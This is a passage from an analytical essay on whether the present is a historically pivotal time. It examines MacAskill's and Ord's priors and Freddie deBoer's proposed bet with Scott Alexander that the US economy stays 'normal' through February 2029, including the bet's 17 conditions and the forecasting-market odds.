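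One in 77,000 is still small, but it is the chance for an individual. If the present generation is the last, no later generation can be more influential, so the same assumptions give it at least a 10% chance of being the most influential from now on. MacAskill therefore can't get his tiny prior without first assuming that we are very likely to survive, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. This doesn't show that Parfit was right, because the 10% chance of extinction was also an assumption.

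Toby Ord had made a related objection in a comment on an earlier version of the paper, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). Alexander says he loosely based his three kinds of event on an argument of Ord's, and this may be the one. Ord says that some decisive events, such as extinction, can only happen once, so an early one prevents any later one, and it is wrong to treat every century of a very long future as equally likely to be decisive. He uses a standard rule for events that have not happened yet, which puts the chance in the next period at roughly one divided by the number of periods so far. Counting centuries gives about 1 in 2,000, while counting human lives gives about 5%, or half that under a slightly different starting assumption.

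MacAskill answered that the same rule would give the first human being a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that person knew billions would follow. Ord replied that he wouldn't use it for strength, since one strong person doesn't rule out another. He also objected that MacAskill's method treats extinction in the next century as almost impossible, whatever the evidence. Ord's side seems the better one, though both men agree that choosing a prior takes judgement.

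MacAskill calls economic growth the strongest argument for thinking that the present is unusually influential, because growth can't continue for long on a historical scale. After 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would be 10<sup>19</sup> times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. So we live in a brief period of rapid change, when humanity is more likely than usual to come across a critical technology. But he cautions that this period may last for centuries, and that growth gives no reason to single out our own century.

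MacAskill has since moved closer to the view he criticised. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. 80,000 Hours titled part of an interview with him "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". It is hard to see how a few years of AI research could have supplied evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten million to one. His change of mind suggests that the original prior was too low, or that he never relied on it as heavily as the argument required.

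### DeBoer's answer, and what he still needs from Alexander

In his reply to Alexander, *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer says that we are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than extraordinary ones. He accepts the 15% productivity figure for the sake of argument, but objects that Alexander's method would have given people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s just as much reason to think their times extraordinary.

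This objection is odd, because they would have been right. Someone born in the 1860s could have lived to see electric light, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb. DeBoer himself insists that these changes were important, and recommends the economist Robert Gordon's history of American growth, which treats 1870 to 1970 as exceptional. He imagines an American who travels from 1910 to 1960 and finds that infant mortality has fallen from about 15% to 2.6%, and that almost every home has plumbing and electricity. A traveller from 1960 to 2010 would find better versions of things that already existed. This is persuasive evidence of a slowdown, but it undermines the temporal Copernican principle. If the most transformative century in 300,000 years ended only about 50 years ago, then we live very close to an exceptional period, and such periods are not scattered at random.

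DeBoer's argument is stronger when he says that growth has already slowed and may slow further, and that nobody should extend an exponential curve forever. But Alexander's calculation requires only a reasonable amount of further progress, and even the slower growth since 1970 is many times faster than any before the Industrial Revolution.

Whether a claim needs extraordinary evidence depends on its prior probability. Suppose we have evidence a hundred times likelier to appear if a revolution is coming than if it isn't. That evidence would raise a prior of 0.033% to only about 3%, but a prior of 20% to about 96%. Alexander shows that the prior for a technological revolution is not tiny, so ordinary good evidence would be enough. But he supplies hardly any such evidence in this post. He rightly says that a newborn who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should forget the low prior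 probability of being born in Los Angeles, but he doesn't say what the equivalent sign would be for AI. He also argues only for a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, which could happen without making ours the most important period in history.

Alexander also doesn't answer deBoer's point about bias. People in many eras have felt strongly that they were living at a turning point, so the feeling is poor evidence, though the bias doesn't make a revolution any less likely. GDP statistics don't depend on anyone's feelings, but the choice between measures might, and Alexander estimated his preferred measure by eye. Bias can also work in the other direction. One reader told deBoer that people may take comfort in believing they will miss nothing wonderful after they die.

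In a later post, *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer again calls the tendency to overrate one's own time one of the two pillars of AI hype, alongside dissatisfaction with modern life. He complains that Alexander has taken "a few weird swipes" at him over this gentle suggestion. He now asks for a different kind of evidence, wanting believers in AI to show him changes instead of predicting them. Within 25 years of becoming a mass product, the car had visibly remade the United States, and anyone on a hill could see at night whether the town below had electricity. This is a fair test of whether a revolution has happened, but it would have given someone in 1900 no reason to expect one from cars.

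## Whether AI will disrupt the economy by 2029: the proposed bet

In mid-February 2026, deBoer turned this demand for visible changes into an offer to bet Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would stay "normal" until 14 February 2029. The offer followed a week of dramatic predictions, two of which Precariat Musings quotes. On 11 February the writer Matt Shumer said that AI was about to do to law, finance and medicine what it had already done to programming, perhaps in less than the one to five years its builders expected. Two days later Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

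DeBoer considers AGI too vague a term to bet on, so he chose economic statistics. In the passage that Kling quotes, he argues that a real revolution should bring mass job losses, soaring productivity, collapsing wages for knowledge workers or extreme concentrations of wealth. He doesn't mind which of these happens, or whether the change is good or bad, as long as it is big enough to show up in national figures.

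### The terms

DeBoer listed 17 conditions and wins only if all of them hold on the final day. Otherwise, Alexander wins. The table shows the conditions with April 2026 odds from *Will the US economy still be "normal" in each of the following ways*, a set of markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts.

| Group | Condition | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
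| | At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force | 87% |
| | No occupational category of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Growth | Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| | Labour productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years | 78% |
| Prices and markets | The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
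| | Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| Companies | The median profit margin in the Fortune 500 is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| | The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| Knowledge work | Employment in professional and business services has fallen by no more than 35% | 87% |
| | Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has fallen by no more than 45% | 85% |
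| | The median real wage in computer and mathematical occupations has fallen by no more than 60% | 92% |
| | Graduates earn at least 30% more than people who only finished high school | 87% |
| Inequality | The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equal incomes) to 1 (one person has everything), is below 0.60 | 92% |
| | The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| | The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
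| | Median household income has fallen by no more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

These limits are extremely wide. Unemployment was a little over 4% in early 2026, so it would have to quadruple to pass its limit. The upper limit on GDP allows growth of more than 10% a year for three years, and the lower one allows a deeper fall than the Great Depression. Productivity would have to grow by about 6.3% a year to pass its three-year limit. It grew by about 3% a year during the internet boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, so deBoer would still win easily if AI matched that boom.

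Many readers told deBoer that he could never lose on an unemployment limit of 18%. In what is evidently his own comment under Kling's post, he replies that he thought the whole point was that AI would soon put huge numbers of people out of work. He also says he struggled to find limits that an unrelated catastrophe wouldn't break, since unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier. That was during the pandemic, although TBPN Digest attributes the figure to the 2008 financial crisis, when the rate peaked at 10%.

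TBPN Digest also describes deBoer as responding to a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will destroy half of all jobs within a couple of years. Amodei's well-known 2025 warning was narrower. He said AI could eliminate half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. If AI pushed unemployment to 15%, Amodei would have been right about something terrible, but deBoer could still win the bet.

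### Alexander's counter-offer

Alexander replied, as quoted in Precariat Musings, that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that AI might need a few more years to affect the economy this profoundly. He wrote, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." This was a counter-offer, though Precariat Musings describes it as accepting the wager with a longer deadline. There is no public sign that the two men ever agreed on terms.

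In his TBPN interview on 18 February, deBoer called the longer deadline a motte-and-bailey, a term Alexander did much to popularise. It means making a bold claim, retreating to a safer one when challenged, and returning to the bold one once the challenger has left. DeBoer said that anyone who really believed the predictions wouldn't find 18% unemployment extravagant.

This is a reasonable complaint about Suleyman, whose deadline falls well before 2029. It would apply to Alexander only if he had made the bold claim first. When *AI 2027*, the scenario he co-wrote, came out, he said there was only about a 20% chance of things going that fast and put his own median later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He links to these remarks in a footnote to *My AI Opinions*. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critique on the rationalist forum LessWrong, Max Harms similarly wrote that almost nobody associated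 with the scenario expected events to move as quickly as it described. So Alexander's counter-offer was in line with what he had already said.

A reader could easily have missed this, because the scenario follows the *mode* (the single most likely date) rather than the *median* (the date with even chances on either side). If an invention has a 20% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 10% chance in each of the next eight years, the mode is 2028 but the median is 2031. In *Links For February 2026* (2026), Alexander says this has been a big problem for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. Its updated model gives 2027–2028 as the mode for an AI that can automate coding, and 2029–2030 as the median. People hear about the first date, then learn about the second and get angry.

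The group had also revised its forecasts. Alexander thinks it is fair to say that it moved most of its dates back by three to five years, with AGI most likely in the early 2030s. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles about the revision contained substantial errors. Lifland gave his median as the beginning of 2035. The revision came out before deBoer's offer, so it can't have been a way of escaping the bet, though anyone who had read only the original scenario would have good reason to feel that the group was retreating from its predictions.

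### What Alexander's forecasts imply

*My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, shows that Alexander's forecast depends little on what happens by 2029. He gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He relies partly on estimates by the research group METR of the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that AI systems can complete. That length has been growing exponentially. He thinks AI is in some sense already clever enough for most knowledge work, since it can answer questions on quantum physics, but still gets confused, makes things up and is bad at acting on its own.

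He then estimates what he calls the diffusion gap, the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs. He halves that figure because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than PC companies' did at the same stage. AGI could shorten the gap by installing itself and training the staff, whereas companies that bought computers had to hire IT departments. Regulation could lengthen it, though he notes that it delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

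If the two estimates are independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by a gap of less than three years is 25% × 25%, or about 6%. This is too high for deBoer's bet, which ends in February 2029, because AGI at the end of 2027 and a gap of nearly three years would end in late 2030. If we spread Alexander's probabilities evenly within each period, the chance that AI is doing half of all knowledge work by the bet's deadline is about 4%.

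The two estimates may not be independent. If AI speeds up its own development, it could both arrive early and spread quickly, which would raise the 6% towards a maximum of 25%. AI could also break one of deBoer's limits long before it does half of all knowledge work. But on these numbers Alexander should expect deBoer to win unless something else goes wrong. If deBoer is certain that AI won't disrupt the economy by 2029, and Alexander is 96% sure, a normal economy in 2029 would favour deBoer's view by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1, which is very weak evidence. The same outcome would be strong evidence against Suleyman's view.

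The counter-offer looks riskier for Alexander than he suggested. By the same method, his June figures give only about a 20% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work by February 2036. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP rises sharply at about the same time. Unless he got favourable odds, he would need AI to break one of the 17 limits years before that.

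The two men would also have had to negotiate new limits for "the same bet" to run for ten years. The S&P 500 gained more than 225% in the decade before deBoer made his offer. Productivity growth of an ordinary 2% a year adds up to 22% over ten years, more than the 20% that deBoer allows for three years. He would probably lose a ten-year bet on the original limits even if AI never improved again.

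### Ways to win for the wrong reason

Kling thinks deBoer was rash to promise that no occupational category would lose half its jobs. Some tiny subcategory might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000, which would decide the bet without showing much about the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts workers into 23 major groups containing 867 detailed occupations, and deBoer doesn't say which level he means. On Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a market on the whole bet, one trader pointed to interpreters and translators as an occupation that AI already threatens.

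If deBoer meant the major groups, his bet is much safer. Another trader noted that the largest change the Bureau projects for any of them between 2024 and 2034 is growth of 12.4%. The same trader admitted that such projections can be far off, since the Bureau had expected healthcare support to grow by 23% in the decade to 2024 and it grew by 88%. But much of that difference arose because the Bureau moved personal care aides into the group from another one. A similar reclassification could make a category appear to lose half its jobs.

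None of the conditions mentions AI, so Alexander could also win the bet because of a war, a pandemic or a financial crisis. American shares lost 57% of their value between 2007 and 2009, close to deBoer's limit of 60%. DeBoer could have added a clause cancelling the bet after an economic catastrophe that had little to do with AI, although he and Alexander might then have argued about the cause.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, did agree on a bet about AI, and it is simpler. Caplan sets out the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size, or at most half of it, in at least one year by the end of 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. A change in one obscure occupation could not decide this bet, though a nuclear war could still win it for Karnofsky.

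Karnofsky's bet has unequal stakes, so he only needs to believe that he has a better than one-in-six chance of winning. DeBoer and Alexander could also have used unequal stakes to keep the 2029 deadline. With a 4% chance of winning, Alexander's fair stake against deBoer's $5,000 would be about $200. A bet on those terms would have shown how far apart their forecasts were, and deBoer could not have called it a retreat.

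### How likely deBoer is to win

Traders on Manifold gave deBoer a 60% chance of winning on the original terms on 18 February 2026, and 61% a few days later. Kling independently estimated about 60%, but he left out the risk from small occupations, so he must think the other conditions are riskier than the traders do. He also thinks many or all of the limits will be breached within six or eight years. In that case deBoer would win the bet but still be wrong, because Kling takes deBoer's scepticism to extend well beyond three years.

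If seventeen conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, all of them would hold only 17% of the time. Multiplying the actual odds in the table gives 8%. But the conditions are far from independent, since a collapse in white-collar work would affect employment, wages, profits and inequality together. DeBoer's chance would be highest, at 71%, if the other conditions failed only when the occupational condition also failed. The market price of 60% is close to this maximum, so traders apparently expect either a normal economy or several failures at once.

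These prices also suggest how much of his risk comes from the occupational condition. Traders gave him a 40% chance of losing the whole bet and gave that condition a 29% chance of failing. If both figures are right, there is only an 11% chance that he loses while the condition holds. The estimate is rough because the two prices are about two months apart, but rewriting that one-sentence condition might have removed much of his risk.

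The prices probably overstate the risk that the safer conditions will fail. A Gini coefficient of 0.60 would be a huge jump for the United States, yet traders gave it an 8% chance. Someone who thinks the true figure is below 1% has little reason to correct the price, because they would have to tie up play money for almost three years to make a small profit. One trader thought no condition except the occupational one had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. An account run by an AI model put deBoer's overall chance of winning at 85–90%, and another user remarked on how consistently AI models predict that AI will change little.

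If Alexander had a 60% chance of losing, an even bet of $5,000 would cost him $1,000 on average, so he had good reason to decline it whatever he thought about AI.

### Productivity and capability

Productivity is the statistic most worth watching, and it has the second-lowest odds in the table. According to TBPN Digest, it grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. Three years at this rate would add about 8%, less than half of what deBoer allows. He is cautious about attributing the growth to AI, and about believing companies that blame AI for layoffs, since this sounds better than admitting they hired too many people.

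DeBoer told his interviewer that American productivity and GDP are growing at almost the same rate as in the mid-1990s, before the internet and the smartphone changed everyday life. The comparison leaves out the boom in between, when productivity growth roughly doubled for several years. But it shows that a technology can transform how people live without permanently changing the growth rate, which is close to what he expects from AI.

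His statistics are also slow to reflect what AI can do. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Until recently, anyone who wanted forecasts of that quality had to pay a team of experts thousands of dollars and wait weeks. Very few people make a living this way, so AI could replace all of them without affecting any of deBoer's 17 conditions. AI could also prove theorems in pure mathematics without affecting the conditions, because a proof may have no economic value for decades. Software is a better test, because developers are one of the five professions whose combined employment deBoer counts. But that condition would still hold if AI wrote nearly all code and companies kept their developers to specify and check it.
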